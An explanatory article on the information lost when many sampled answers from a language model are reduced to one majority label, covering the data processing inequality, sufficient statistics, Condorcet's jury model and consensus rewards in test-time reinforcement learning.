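# What is lost when many sampled answers are reduced to one majority label: the data processing inequality and the limits of consensus rewards

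## How do many sampled answers become one label and one reward?

A language model generates text by drawing tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, one after another, so repeated runs on the same question can end in different answers. People answering independently also give different answers. In both cases, it is common to keep only the most frequent answer, called the majority label, although it is strictly a plurality because it can win with well under half of the votes. Under the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, nothing computed from the answers alone can contain more information about the truth than the answers themselves. Reducing them to one label can also lose information, which matters more in practice now that researchers train models on majority labels that no one has checked.

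Dataset builders have long had several annotators label the same image or sentence, then recorded the most common label. For language models, voting over samples goes back to *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which proposed a method called self-consistency to improve a model's answers without further training. They had the model write out its reasoning 40 times per question and returned the most frequent final answer. With Google's PaLM-540B, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more often than faulty ones do.

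Majority labels were later used to train models. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks normally rewards correct answers, so it needs a verifier, an outside check such as an answer key or a proof checker. Without a verifier, the reward has to come from the model itself. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) divides such rewards into those that measure the model's confidence in its own text and those that measure agreement among several samples. It lists test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) among the early work on agreement. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method, which trains a model on unlabelled questions using its own majority label in place of the answer key. A consensus reward is any training reward computed only from agreement among a model's own samples. TTRL's version, the majority reward, gives 1 to each response that matches the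 majority label and 0 to the others.

### From 32 rollouts to one update

Suppose a model is asked how many squares, of all sizes, lie along the lines of a four-by-four grid. The right answer, written A, is 30: sixteen squares of side one, nine of side two, four of side three, and the grid itself. The model produces 32 rollouts, each a complete sampled response with its reasoning and final answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same number for each question. The votes below are invented, but the procedure is the usual one.

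A fixed program first extracts the final answer from each rollout and discards the rest, including the calculations, false starts and corrections. Wang, Wei and colleagues took whatever followed the phrase "The answer is". In *When2Think* (2026), the prompt asks the model to put its answer in a LaTeX box, and a program called Math-Verify tests whether two expressions are symbolically equal. Without such a test, votes for "1/2" and "0.5" would count toward different answers. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a second language model extracts the answer, because ordinary programs have trouble with unparsable output and with equal answers in different notation. Ordinary programs can also misread an answer. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a parser that dropped the exponent from a², which no later step can restore. Even a perfect parser discards the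 reasoning, and this may well be the largest loss, since a reader who could follow the calculations might be able to tell a sound rollout from one that reached its answer by luck.

Suppose we count the answers and find that 14 rollouts give 30, 11 give 16 (counting only the smallest squares), 5 give 29 (omitting the grid itself) and 2 give 25 (omitting squares with sides longer than two). These vote counts, written N, omit the order of the samples. If the rollouts are independent draws, the order carries no information about the right answer, so losing it does no harm. The counts also omit the probability the model assigned to each rollout. Wang, Wei and colleagues weighted the votes by that probability, adjusted for length, and got 74.1 percent on GSM8K, against 74.4 percent for the plain count, because the adjusted probabilities were all close to one another.

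The majority label, written L, is then 30. Its vote share is 14/32, or 44 percent, and its margin over the answer 16 is three votes. L doesn't record the minority answers, the share or the margin, and a unanimous vote for 30 would have produced the same label. Among four candidates, 32 votes can be split in 6,545 ways, but the label has only four possible values. The code that Zuo and colleagues published uses a Python counter that picks the tied answer that appeared first, so the order of the samples can affect the label only when there is a tie.

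Discarding the margin hides how weakly the votes support the label. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) treats the vote as an estimate of the model's own most probable answer and derives how many samples suffice to find it. If the true gap between the top two of four candidates were 3/32, the paper's simplest bound would require about 930 samples for 95 percent confidence. The bound is conservative, but a three-vote lead among 32 samples is still weak evidence even of what the model itself prefers, and a second batch could easily put the answer 16 in front.

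Each rollout earns 1 if its answer equals L and 0 if it does not. Fourteen rollouts get 1, and the other eighteen get 0, whether they missed one square or almost half of them. Since the label is right, an answer key would have given the same rewards. But if the top two counts were swapped, so that 16 had 14 votes and 30 had 11, the eleven correct rollouts would earn nothing. Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, criticize majority voting with a similar example, in which a wrong answer gets seven votes and the right one gets four. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, make the same criticism and also object that all matching rollouts get the same reward however they reached the answer.

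Finally, Zuo and colleagues use the rewards to update the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In the grid example the mean is 0.44, so the matching rollouts get +1.13 and the rest get −0.88. The update then makes the tokens in the matching rollouts more probable and those in the others less probable.

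The update recovers some of the information that the earlier steps discarded. It acts on the whole rollout, so it reinforces the reasoning along with the answer, including any flawed steps. It also reflects the majority's share, through the mean reward. In a vote of 31 to 1, each matching rollout would get only +0.18 and the one non-matching rollout would get −5.57. In a unanimous vote, every rollout would get zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. The update does not recover the runner-up's count, or therefore the margin. Details vary between methods. Zuo and colleagues take the vote over 64 rollouts and train on 32 of them, while Wang, Wang and colleagues skip the numerical reward and train on pairs in which a matching rollout is preferred to a non-matching one.

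### Entropy and mutual information

To put a number on such losses one needs a unit, and the usual unit is the bit. The entropy of a random quantity X measures how uncertain X is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible values of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Seeing how it fell rules out half of the probability, which is how *A visual introduction to information theory* (2022) explains the unit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.469 bits, because the result is mostly what one expected, and a two-headed coin has none. Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, gets the formula by counting. Among long runs of n tosses, only about 2 to the power nH sequences are at all likely to occur, so a thousand tosses of the biased coin yield about 469 bits.

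Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. Witten explains it with a message sent over a noisy telephone line. Suppose the message is the result of a fair coin toss, and the listener mishears it one time in ten. Whichever result the listener hears, it is right with probability 0.9, so the remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits, the same as the entropy of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

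Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

For the telephone, the mutual information between X and Y is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only if X and Y are independent.

Mutual information is an average, so a single message can leave the listener more uncertain than before. Suppose the friend tosses the biased coin instead and reports the result over the same line. Hearing "tails" now leaves the listener at even odds, which is more uncertain than before the call, while hearing "heads" leaves almost no doubt. Averaged over both, 0.258 of the original 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 0.211 bits. The line is as reliable as it was, but the listener had less to learn. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) defines the information an experiment provides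 relative to what the experimenter knew beforehand, expressed as a prior probability distribution.

### What is random when the answer is fixed?

In the grid example, the right answer A is fixed at 30 before any sampling. Under these definitions, A therefore has zero entropy, and its mutual information with the votes, the label or anything else is also zero. To measure information about the right answer, we have to say where the uncertainty in A comes from.

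Drawing questions at random from a population makes the correct answer A random. For example, half the questions on a long list of yes-or-no questions might have the answer yes, and a model's majority label L might be right on 90% of the questions of each kind. For a question drawn at random from this list, A is equally likely to be yes or no, and L matches A with probability 0.9, as in the telephone example, so I(A;L) is 0.531 bits per question.

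The uncertainty can also belong to an observer. Someone who has not solved the grid problem, and who gives 30 and 16 equal odds, has one bit of uncertainty about A, and the votes may reduce it. How much they reduce it depends on how the observer believes the model would tend to vote if the answer were 30 and if it were 16. The observer cannot get that belief from the 32 votes. Wang, Wang and colleagues point out that a model that firmly favours a wrong answer produces the same decisive majorities as a model that firmly favours the right one, and that without outside supervision there is in general no way to tell them apart.

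Information about whether a random rollout is correct is different from information about the right answer. Pick one of the 32 rollouts at random and let C be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because the pick is random, C is uncertain even to someone who knows that A is 30. With 14 correct rollouts out of 32, its entropy is 0.989 bits. The majority reward removes all that uncertainty, because the label is right and the reward therefore equals C. On this question, then, the reward carries 0.989 bits about the rollout's correctness and zero bits about the right answer.

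With the top two counts swapped, the majority reward still carries 0.386 bits about C, even though every rewarded rollout is now wrong. Mutual information measures how closely two quantities are related, regardless of the direction of the relation. Someone who knew that the label was wrong could use a reward of 1 as a sure sign of error. A training algorithm runs without that information, so it pushes the model towards 16. Du and colleagues' theorem on the information lost in majority voting is about the rollout-level relation between a random rollout's true reward and its majority reward. A claim about how well a vote identifies the truth concerns A instead.

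The accuracy of the labels can differ widely from the accuracy of the rewards. Zuo and colleagues measured both for the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for school students. At the start of training, the majority label was right for only 37 percent of the questions, but 92 percent of the individual rewards were right. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that its most frequent answer made up only 16.6 percent of the samples, and a wrong answer that doesn't match a wrong label still correctly receives a reward of 0. In the swapped grid example, where the errors cluster on 16, only 7 of the 32 rewards are right.

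The 92 percent is hard to interpret without a baseline. Before training, the model answered correctly in only 12.9 percent of its attempts, so a rule that gave every rollout a reward of 0 would have been right about 87 percent of the time while carrying no information about C.

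## What does the data processing inequality say, and when does the majority label lose nothing?

The inequality applies to a chain of quantities in which each depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. Here the chain is A → N → L. The right answer A influences how the votes fall, the vote counts N record them, and a program works out the majority label L from the counts without consulting A again. Under that condition,

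I(A;L) ≤ I(A;N).

Someone who checks the label against an answer key ends up with more information than the votes contained, but the extra information comes from the key, which is outside the chain. Ties cause no problem as long as whatever settles them, such as a coin toss or the order of the samples, carries no information about A.

The proof needs one more quantity. The conditional mutual information I(A;N|L) is the average number of bits by which the counts reduce uncertainty about A for someone who already has the label. By the chain rule, the information in two quantities together is the information in one of them plus whatever the other adds. One can apply the rule to N and L in either order:

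I(A;N,L) = I(A;L) + I(A;N|L)

I(A;N,L) = I(A;N) + I(A;L|N)

The last term of the second line is zero, because the label adds nothing for someone who has the counts. Equating the two lines gives

I(A;N) = I(A;L) + I(A;N|L).

The term I(A;N|L) is the mutual information between A and N among cases with the same label, averaged over the labels. Mutual information is never negative, so the average cannot be negative, and the inequality follows.

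The equation is more useful than the inequality because it gives the exact amount of information lost when the counts are reduced to a label, which is I(A;N|L) bits. Ghurye (1968) proved a general version of this identity in *Information and Sufficient Sub-fields*, extending results from Kullback and Leibler's *On information and sufficiency* (1951).

A majority label omits the margin of the vote, which can matter even with three samples. Suppose a question has two candidate answers, equally likely beforehand, and each of three independent samples is right with probability 0.7. After a 3–0 vote, the leading answer is right with probability 0.343/(0.343 + 0.027), or 0.927. After a 2–1 vote, two opposing votes cancel and the probability is 0.7, the same as after a single sample. Someone who has only the label cannot tell these cases apart and must assign both the label's overall accuracy, 0.784.

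### Sufficiency

The loss is zero if and only if A and N are independent among the cases that share a label. Put in terms of the posterior, meaning the probabilities of the candidate answers once the evidence is in, the requirement is

P(A = a | N = n) = P(A = a | L = ℓ)

for every answer a and every set of counts n whose majority label is ℓ. All the vote counts that produce a given label must lead to the same posterior. If they do, then H(A|N) equals H(A|L) and nothing is lost. If even one set of counts that can actually occur leads to a different posterior, the average contains a positive term and the label has lost something. In the three-vote example, 0.927 and 0.7 are different posteriors under one label.

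A summary that meets this requirement is a sufficient statistic. Fisher introduced the name in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922), which describes the object of statistical methods as "the reduction of data". He noted that much of the information in a sample is irrelevant to the question at hand, and wanted summaries that discard only that part. He called a statistic sufficient if no other statistic from the same sample adds information about the unknown quantity. Cosma Shalizi's annotated bibliography *Sufficient Statistics* traces the idea, though not the name, to Fisher's 1920 paper on two ways of estimating the spread of normally distributed measurements. One formula averages the squared deviations and the other averages their absolute sizes. Both approach the right value in large samples, but the second needs 14 percent more observations to be as accurate.

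Whether a summary is sufficient depends on how the data arise. The average of a set of measurements is sufficient for their true mean if the errors are normal with a known spread. It is not sufficient in Fisher's counterexample, where lines drawn at random through a point cross a straight line some distance away. The crossings scatter so widely that the average of a hundred locates their centre no better than a single crossing does, although the median locates it fairly well. Similarly, we can't tell whether the majority label is sufficient without specifying how the sampled answers are distributed for each possible correct answer.

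Fisher's measure of information was different from Shannon's, but Kullback and Leibler connected sufficiency to information theory through what is now called relative entropy or Kullback-Leibler divergence. It measures how strongly an observation tends to favour a true hypothesis over a false one. They also considered what to do when no sufficient summary is available. In their example, an observation falls into one of four categories, which have probability 0.25 each under one hypothesis and 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 under the other. The statistician must choose how to divide the categories into two groups, and then learns only which group the observation fell into. The blog post *Kullback and Leibler* (2014) calculates that putting category 1 with 2 and category 3 with 4 keeps 91 percent of the divergence, while putting 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 keeps only 9 percent. The post notes, with some puzzlement,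 that the original paper names a different grouping as the best. Both of these summaries have only two possible values, so the size of a summary is a poor guide to how much information it loses.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sufficient statistic. Continuity of divergence and mutual information* proves the standard result that a summary is sufficient exactly when the data processing inequality holds with equality for every prior. One prior isn't always enough, because an observer who is already certain of the answer loses nothing under any summary. When there are finitely many candidate answers, though, checking a single prior that gives each of them a nonzero probability is enough. Statisticians have also defined sufficiency in other ways, and *Relative information spectra with applications to statistical inference* (Verdú, 2024) shows that the leading definitions agree under mild technical conditions,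 which always hold for a finite number of votes over a finite list of answers.

### From final answers to counts

The counts omit the order of the votes, but when samples are independent, the order carries no information about the right answer. Let q(j|a) be the probability that a sample gives answer j when the right answer is a, and let n_j be the number of votes for j. The probability of a sequence of final answers is the product, over all j, of q(j|a) raised to the power n_j. This probability depends on the sequence only through the counts, so the counts are sufficient by a criterion due to Fisher, which is proved on MIT OpenCourseWare. The simplest case is a series of coin flips, where the number of heads contains all the information the flips give about the coin's bias.

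The argument requires only that the rollouts be exchangeable, which is a weaker condition than independence. Exchangeability means that any reordering of the same answers is as probable as the original, whichever answer is right. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan treat rollouts as independent once the prompt is fixed. For an observer who knows the right answer but not which question the model was asked, they are not independent, because a correct first rollout suggests an easy question, which makes a correct second one more likely. They are still exchangeable, however. The 32 votes in the grid example, split 14, 11, 5 and 2, could have arrived in about 315 trillion different orders. Under exchangeability, all of these orders are equally likely if the right answer is 30, and equally likely if it is 16, so seeing the actual order does not help to decide between them.

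Exchangeability fails if the model can see earlier samples when it generates later ones, as when several copies of a model debate. It also fails if the votes come from different models or people and some are more reliable than others, because it matters who cast which vote. For independent rollouts of one model under one prompt, the counts keep all the information about A in the final answers, and any further loss occurs when the program reduces the counts to a label.

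### Cases in which the label is sufficient

With one sample, the label names the answer that received the only vote, so the counts and the label determine each other and nothing is lost. Information can already be lost with two samples. The code of Zuo and colleagues breaks ties in favor of the answer that came first, so the label from two samples is always the first answer and the second vote has no effect on it.

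The label is also sufficient if the samples always agree. A model that generates text without randomness gives the same answer 32 times, so if the label is 30, all 32 answers were 30. One unanimous vote is not enough, because if the model could have split its votes, someone who sees only the label can't know that it didn't.

If the label determines the correct answer, the counts add no information about it. This is because I(A;N|L) cannot exceed H(A|L), the uncertainty that remains once the label is known, and here H(A|L) is zero. The label can determine the correct answer even when the label itself is wrong. If a model's majority were 16 on every grid question whose answer is 30, and never 16 on any other question, then the label 16 would reveal that the answer is 30. The label also loses nothing in the trivial case where the model votes the same way whatever the correct answer is, because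 the counts then carry no information about the answer.

These are nearly the only cases in which the label is sufficient. Suppose there are three or more samples, independent and drawn from the same distribution given A, and every candidate answer has some chance of appearing whatever the truth. Take two possible right answers, a and b, and let r_j be the ratio q(j|a)/q(j|b), the factor by which one vote for j multiplies the odds of a over b. A unanimous vote of n samples for j multiplies the odds by r_j to the power n. If one of those votes goes to k instead, the label is still j, but the factor is r_j to the power n − 1, times r_k. If the label is sufficient, these two factors must be equal, so r_j must equal r_k. This holds for every pair of answers, so all the ratios are equal, and they must equal 1 because the probabilities q(j|a) and q(j|b) each add up to 1 over all j. Under these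 assumptions, then, the label is sufficient only if the model votes the same way whichever answer is right, in which case the votes carry no information about A.

A language model sampled with ordinary randomness gives most plausible answers some probability, so the exceptions rarely hold exactly, but they can hold approximately. If the right answer is always the most likely vote, the majority label from a very large sample nearly determines it, and the loss shrinks towards zero. The label could also be nearly sufficient across a mixed set of questions, where the samples are exchangeable but not independent given A. If large majorities were right no more often than small ones, the vote counts would add little to the label. Whether this is true of language models has to be measured.

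### One best guess and every other use

In the three-vote example, the label loses information, but the loss does not matter to someone who only has to name one answer. The leading answer is the more probable one whether the vote is 3–0 or 2–1, so a person with the counts and a person with the label always name the same answer and are right 78.4 percent of the time.

Suppose instead that they may abstain, and should answer only when at least 90 percent sure. The person who sees the counts answers after 3–0 votes, with a 92.7 percent chance of being right, and abstains after 2–1 votes. The person who sees only the label is never more than 78.4 percent sure, so never answers.

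Outside evidence has a similar effect. Suppose the two answers are X and Y, and other evidence makes Y 80 percent likely before the vote. A 3–0 vote for X raises its probability to 76 percent, so the person with the counts switches to X. A 2–1 vote for X raises it only to 37 percent. For someone who sees only the label, a majority for X raises its probability to 48 percent, so the best policy is always to choose Y. That policy is right 80 percent of the time, while the person with the counts is right 84.7 percent of the time. Labels also lose information when two votes are combined. If one batch of three goes 3–0 for X and another goes 2–1 for Y, the two labels cancel, but with equal priors the six votes together make X 84 percent likely.

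Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), building on work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, calls one source of data, or experiment, more informative than another if one can do at least as well with it in every decision problem. Vote counts are at least as informative as the label in this sense, because anyone who has them can compute the label and act on it. Blackwell showed that one experiment is more informative than another whenever one can use its result to simulate the other's by a random procedure that does not depend on the truth. The 1951 paper proved the converse only for two hypotheses. Sherman and Stein proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed the finiteness restriction.

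The converse implies that the majority label is as good as the vote counts in every decision problem only if one can simulate the counts from the label alone, which requires the label to be sufficient. An insufficient label therefore does worse than the counts in at least one decision problem, though a given user may not face that problem.

Blackwell's work also shows why the majority label can lose nothing when the task is to name one answer. The posterior from the poorer data is always an average of the posteriors that the richer data would have produced. In the three-vote example, 37 percent of majorities are unanimous, so the posterior given only the majority label is 0.37 × 0.927 + 0.63 × 0.7 = 0.784. The chance of a correct guess is the larger of the two posterior probabilities, so averaging leaves the overall chance unchanged as long as the same answer leads in every case being averaged.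 Entropy is strictly concave, so averaging unequal posteriors always raises the uncertainty, and mutual information falls even when accuracy stays the same.

### When the most frequent answer is the most probable one

That the leading answer is also the most probable one is itself an assumption about the votes. Suppose there are K candidate answers, equally likely beforehand. Each sample is independently right with probability p, and the errors spread evenly, so each wrong answer has probability (1 − p)/(K − 1). If the right answer is a and it received n_a of the n votes, the probability of the observed counts is proportional to

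p^(n_a) × [(1 − p)/(K − 1)]^(n − n_a).

With a uniform prior, the posterior probability of a is proportional to the same expression. Dividing out the factors common to all the answers leaves

P(A = a | N) ∝ ρ^(n_a), where ρ = p(K − 1)/(1 − p).

Each additional vote multiplies an answer's odds by ρ, which exceeds 1 exactly when p exceeds 1/K. In that case, the answer with the most votes is the most probable. If p were below 1/K, the ranking would reverse and the answer with the fewest votes would be the best guess.

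In the grid example there are four candidates, and if p is 0.4 then ρ is 2. With votes of 14, 11, 5 and 2, the answer 30 has probability 0.887 of being right and 16 has probability 0.111. A unanimous vote for 30 would give the same label with less than one chance in a billion of error. The 0.887 depends on the value chosen for p, but the ranking requires only that p exceed one quarter. Majority voting therefore has the advantage of giving the best guess without an estimate of how reliable the voters are, while calculating a confidence level from the counts requires one.

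In July 2026, Nagananda, Varshney and Varshney proved the same result in a different setting in *Regret-weighted Bayes Fusion for Distributed Experimental Design*. Several sites, such as laboratories or clinics, each recommend one of several possible experiments, and a central body chooses one for all of them. They show that majority vote is the best rule if every option is equally likely to be right beforehand, every site is equally reliable with errors spread evenly over the wrong options, and all mistakes are equally bad. Their counterexample, with three options and three sites, drops the assumption of equal reliability. Two sites are barely better than chance, recommending the right option with probability 0.36 and each wrong one with probability 0.32. The third recommends the right option with probability 0.9 and each wrong one with probability 0.05. The weak sites both recommend option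 1 and the strong site recommends option 2. The probability of those votes is 0.00648 if option 1 is right, 0.09216 if option 2 is right and 0.00512 if option 3 is right. Option 2 is therefore right with probability 0.89, but majority vote chooses option 1.

In this example, the important information is lost when the votes are reduced to counts, before the majority rule is applied. Someone who knew only that option 1 had two votes and option 2 had one would have to allow for all three possible arrangements of votes among the sites. Option 1 would then be right with probability 0.64, so the majority choice is the better one given the counts alone. Knowing which site cast each vote reverses that choice. The example is therefore relevant to panels of different models or human annotators, and much less so to repeated samples from one model, which are exchangeable.

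Weighting voters by reliability also requires knowing how reliable they are. Truth discovery algorithms estimate this from past votes, without an answer key. Aeeneh, Zlatanov and Yu (2023) conclude in *New Bounds on the Accuracy of Majority Voting for Multi-Class Classification* that such algorithms at best amplify majority voting, making fewer errors where it already does well and more where it does badly.

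For a single model, the assumption most likely to fail is that errors spread evenly. On the grid question, counting only the smallest squares is a far more tempting mistake than most others. Suppose 30 and 16 are the only candidates. When the right answer is 30, the model gives 30 in 45 percent of rollouts and 16 in 55 percent. When the right answer is 16, it gives 16 in 95 percent and 30 in 5 percent. If two of three rollouts give 16 and one gives 30, the votes favour 30 by odds of three to one, because the model rarely gives 30 when the right answer is 16.

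In this example, more samples make the label worse. With hundreds of rollouts, the majority is almost certain to be 16 whichever answer is right, so the label carries almost no information. The share of votes for 30 would show which answer is right, because it would be near 45 percent in one case and near 5 percent in the other. Aeeneh and colleagues prove more generally that the error of majority voting falls exponentially with the number of independent voters if certain conditions hold, and otherwise grows with it. But reading the minority votes correctly requires knowing how the model errs, which has to be learned from questions with known answers.

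## How many bits does the majority label lose?

The loss, I(A;N|L), is zero only in special cases. Its size depends on how many votes there are, how accurate they are, and how much their accuracy varies from one question to the next. The simplest setting for calculating it is the jury model that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Jurors choose between two verdicts. Each juror is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, whichever verdict is correct, and the jurors vote independently given the correct verdict. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of an odd number of jurors becomes more likely to be right as the jury grows, with a probability that tends to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) criticizes these assumptions at length, but they work well for a first calculation. A language model that answers yes-or-no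 questions fits them if it is equally accurate on every question.

### Five votes at 60 percent accuracy

Suppose a question has two candidate answers, equally likely beforehand, and five votes are each right with probability 0.6. A 4–1 split in favour of the right answer has probability 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4, or 0.259. A 4–1 split against it has probability 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴, or 0.077. After a 4–1 vote, then, the leading answer is right with probability 0.259/(0.259 + 0.077), or 0.771. The same calculation for each split gives this table:

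| Split | Margin | Probability of the split | Leading answer is right | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 1 | 0.576 | 0.600 | 0.971 |
| 4–1 | 3 | 0.336 | 0.771 | 0.776 |
| 5–0 | 5 | 0.088 | 0.884 | 0.519 |

Someone who sees the counts has, on average, 0.8655 bits of uncertainty left from the original one bit, so the counts supply 0.1345 bits. Someone who sees only the label knows that the majority is right 68.3 percent of the time, which leaves 0.9016 bits of uncertainty. The label therefore supplies 0.0984 bits, or 73 percent of what the counts supply.

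The missing 0.036 bits exceed the 0.029 bits that a single vote supplies in this example. The counts from four votes supply 0.110 bits, more than the majority label from five votes does.

### The margin and the proportion

The probabilities in the table follow from a formula that Condorcet gave for even prior odds. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, extends it to any prior. If an answer has prior probability r and leads by m votes, the probability that it is right is

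r p^m / (r p^m + (1 − r)(1 − p)^m).

Opposing votes cancel in pairs, so the formula uses the margin between the two sides, not the total number of votes or the proportion on each side. When p is 0.6, a 3–0 vote and a 4–1 vote both give 0.771.

List compares a jury that votes 12–0 with one that votes 507–493. The second majority is only 50.7 percent, but it is more reliable because its margin is 14 votes rather than 12. If each juror is right with probability p = 0.6 and the prior odds are even, the unanimous jury is right with probability 0.992 and the divided one with probability 0.997.

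This matters for rules that require more than a simple majority. In one of List's cases, the prior probability of guilt is one in a thousand, jurors are right 60 percent of the time, and conviction requires 99 percent certainty. The jury then needs at least 29 more votes to convict than to acquit. A jury of 29 would have to be unanimous, while in a jury of 600, 315 votes to convict, or 52.5 percent, would be enough. Under a fixed two-thirds rule, a very large jury would almost always acquit a guilty defendant, because only about 60 percent of these jurors would vote to convict.

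List also distinguishes the evidence that exactly h of n jurors voted for a verdict from the evidence that a majority did. He recommends using the exact split because it contains more information. The exact split corresponds to the vote counts, and the fact of a majority corresponds to the label. In Condorcet's model with a fixed number of votes, the label omits only the margin.

So the label would lose nothing if the margin were always the same. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use a voting rule with this property. Their system solved a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes over a million moves. For each move, it sampled answers from a language model until one answer led every other by k votes. For the worst case, in which the right move competes with a single alternative, they arrive at Condorcet's formula with k as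 the margin.

When each sample is right with probability p = 0.6 and voting stops once one of two answers leads by k = 3 votes, the winner is right with probability 0.771 however many votes it took. The full record of votes therefore adds no information about the correct answer beyond the winner. This rule takes 8.1 samples on average and gives a label worth 0.224 bits, compared with 0.164 bits for the majority label from a fixed nine samples. The rule does better because it takes more samples when the vote is close, where a fixed number would leave a less reliable label.

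### The limit for weak evidence

For a fixed number of votes, how much the label can lose is simple to estimate if the votes are only slightly better than coin tosses. Let each vote be right with probability (1 + ε)/2, so that ε is 0.2 in the five-vote example and zero for a coin toss. Let (1 + x)/2 be the probability that the leading answer is right. When x is small, evidence that leads to this probability supplies about x²/(2 ln 2) bits. By Condorcet's formula, x is close to mε when the margin is m and mε is small.

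Someone who sees the counts has a different x for each margin m, so their information depends on the average of m². For someone who sees only the label, the probability that the leading answer is right is an average over all margins, so their x is ε times the average margin and their information depends on the square of that average.

As ε shrinks, the votes behave more and more like tosses of a fair coin. The margin then behaves like |S_n|, where S_n is the position after n steps of a simple random walk, which moves one step forward or one step back with equal probability. The average of S_n² is n, and so

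I(A;N) ≈ n ε²/(2 ln 2)

I(A;L) ≈ (E|S_n|)² ε²/(2 ln 2).

The majority label keeps a fraction (E|S_n|)²/n of the information. Since E[S_n²] = n, the fraction lost is the variance of the margin |S_n| divided by n.

With one vote, the margin is always 1 and the fraction kept is 1. With three votes, the margin is 3 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, so the average margin is 1.5 and the fraction is 1.5²/3, or 0.75. With five votes, the average margin is 1.875 and the fraction is 0.703. The label kept 73 percent in the worked example because votes that are right 60 percent of the time are somewhat stronger than those in the limit.

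*A Sharp Small-Coefficient Variant of Khintchine's Inequality and the Sharp π/2 Theorem* (Yu, 2026), a study of functions of coin tosses, gives a formula for the same fraction at any odd number of votes n. The fraction falls to 0.647 at 31 votes and tends to 2/π, or about 0.637, as n grows. The π comes from the normal distribution. For large n, the position of a random walk after n steps, divided by √n, is approximately a standard normal variable. The average absolute value of that variable is √(2/π), and the limit is its square.

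The majority label keeps a slightly smaller fraction of the information when the number of votes is even. A 32nd vote can turn a one-vote lead into a tie but cannot reverse it. If a coin toss or the order of the samples then breaks the tie, the label is exactly as accurate with 32 votes as with 31. The extra vote still adds information to the counts, so the fraction kept drops to 0.627. For even numbers of votes, the fraction rises from one half with two votes towards 2/π.

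Replacing majority rule would not help here. For any rule that reduces the votes to one of two labels and treats both answers alike, x is ε times the average lead of the answer it picks. That lead is greatest when the rule always picks the leading answer, as majority rule does. Yu proves a more general result for any two-valued function of independent coin tosses. If the function's correlation with each toss is small, the sum of the squared correlations can exceed 2/π only slightly.

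### The same loss in a radio receiver

Communications engineers know this factor from one-bit quantization, in which a receiver measures a noisy signal but records only whether the measurement was above a threshold. Receivers do this because precise converters may be impractical at high sampling rates. *At Low SNR Asymmetric Quantizers Are Better* (Koch and Lapidoth, 2012) studies a channel with normally distributed noise. When the signal is weak, a receiver with its threshold at zero gets only 2/π as much information per unit of energy as one that keeps the whole measurement. The transmitter needs π/2 times the power to compensate, which is 57 percent more, or about 2 decibels.

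In Condorcet's model with many weak votes, the votes for one answer minus the votes for the other approximately follow a normal distribution, with a mean slightly on the right answer's side of zero. The counts give both the size and the sign of this difference, while the label gives only the sign. So it takes about 57 percent more samples for the label to supply as much information as the counts.

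Koch and Lapidoth's main result is that a receiver can avoid the 2-decibel loss. The transmitter has to send nothing most of the time and a strong pulse occasionally, and the receiver has to raise its threshold so that noise alone almost never crosses it. As the average power falls, the pulses must become stronger without limit. If the transmitter's peak power is capped, no one-bit quantizer can avoid the 2-decibel loss. Condorcet's model resembles the capped case because every vote is equally weak, so the evidence can't be concentrated in a few strong votes. But the comparison suggests that a high threshold could be useful when the evidence is concentrated in a minority of questions.

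### Strong evidence

The factor 2/π applies only when all the votes together are weak evidence, which means that ε√n must be small. If the accuracy is fixed and the number of votes grows, the evidence eventually becomes strong and the loss disappears. The same happens if the number of votes is fixed and their accuracy rises. For five votes, with each figure rounded separately:

| Accuracy of one vote | Counts (bits) | Label (bits) | Lost (bits) | Share kept |
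|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 71% |
| 0.60 | 0.135 | 0.098 | 0.036 | 73% |
| 0.70 | 0.447 | 0.358 | 0.088 | 80% |
| 0.80 | 0.764 | 0.681 | 0.083 | 89% |
| 0.90 | 0.957 | 0.929 | 0.028 | 97% |

The majority label loses few bits at 0.55 because the sampled answers contain little information to begin with. It also loses few at 0.90, because the label alone leaves little uncertainty for the margin to reduce.

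The loss cannot exceed H(A|L), so it vanishes as the label's error rate falls to zero. The information in the label then approaches H(A), the entropy of the right answer. The information in the counts lies between these two quantities, so it approaches H(A) as well. This argument also works for more than two candidate answers, under the conditions in which Aeeneh and colleagues proved that the label's error rate falls to zero.

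The loss can take many votes to approach zero. With 60 percent accuracy, the counts from 25 votes carry 0.49 bits and the majority label carries 0.38, a loss of 0.11 bits, which is three times the loss with five votes. With 201 votes, the label is right 99.8 percent of the time, and the loss cannot exceed about 0.02 bits.

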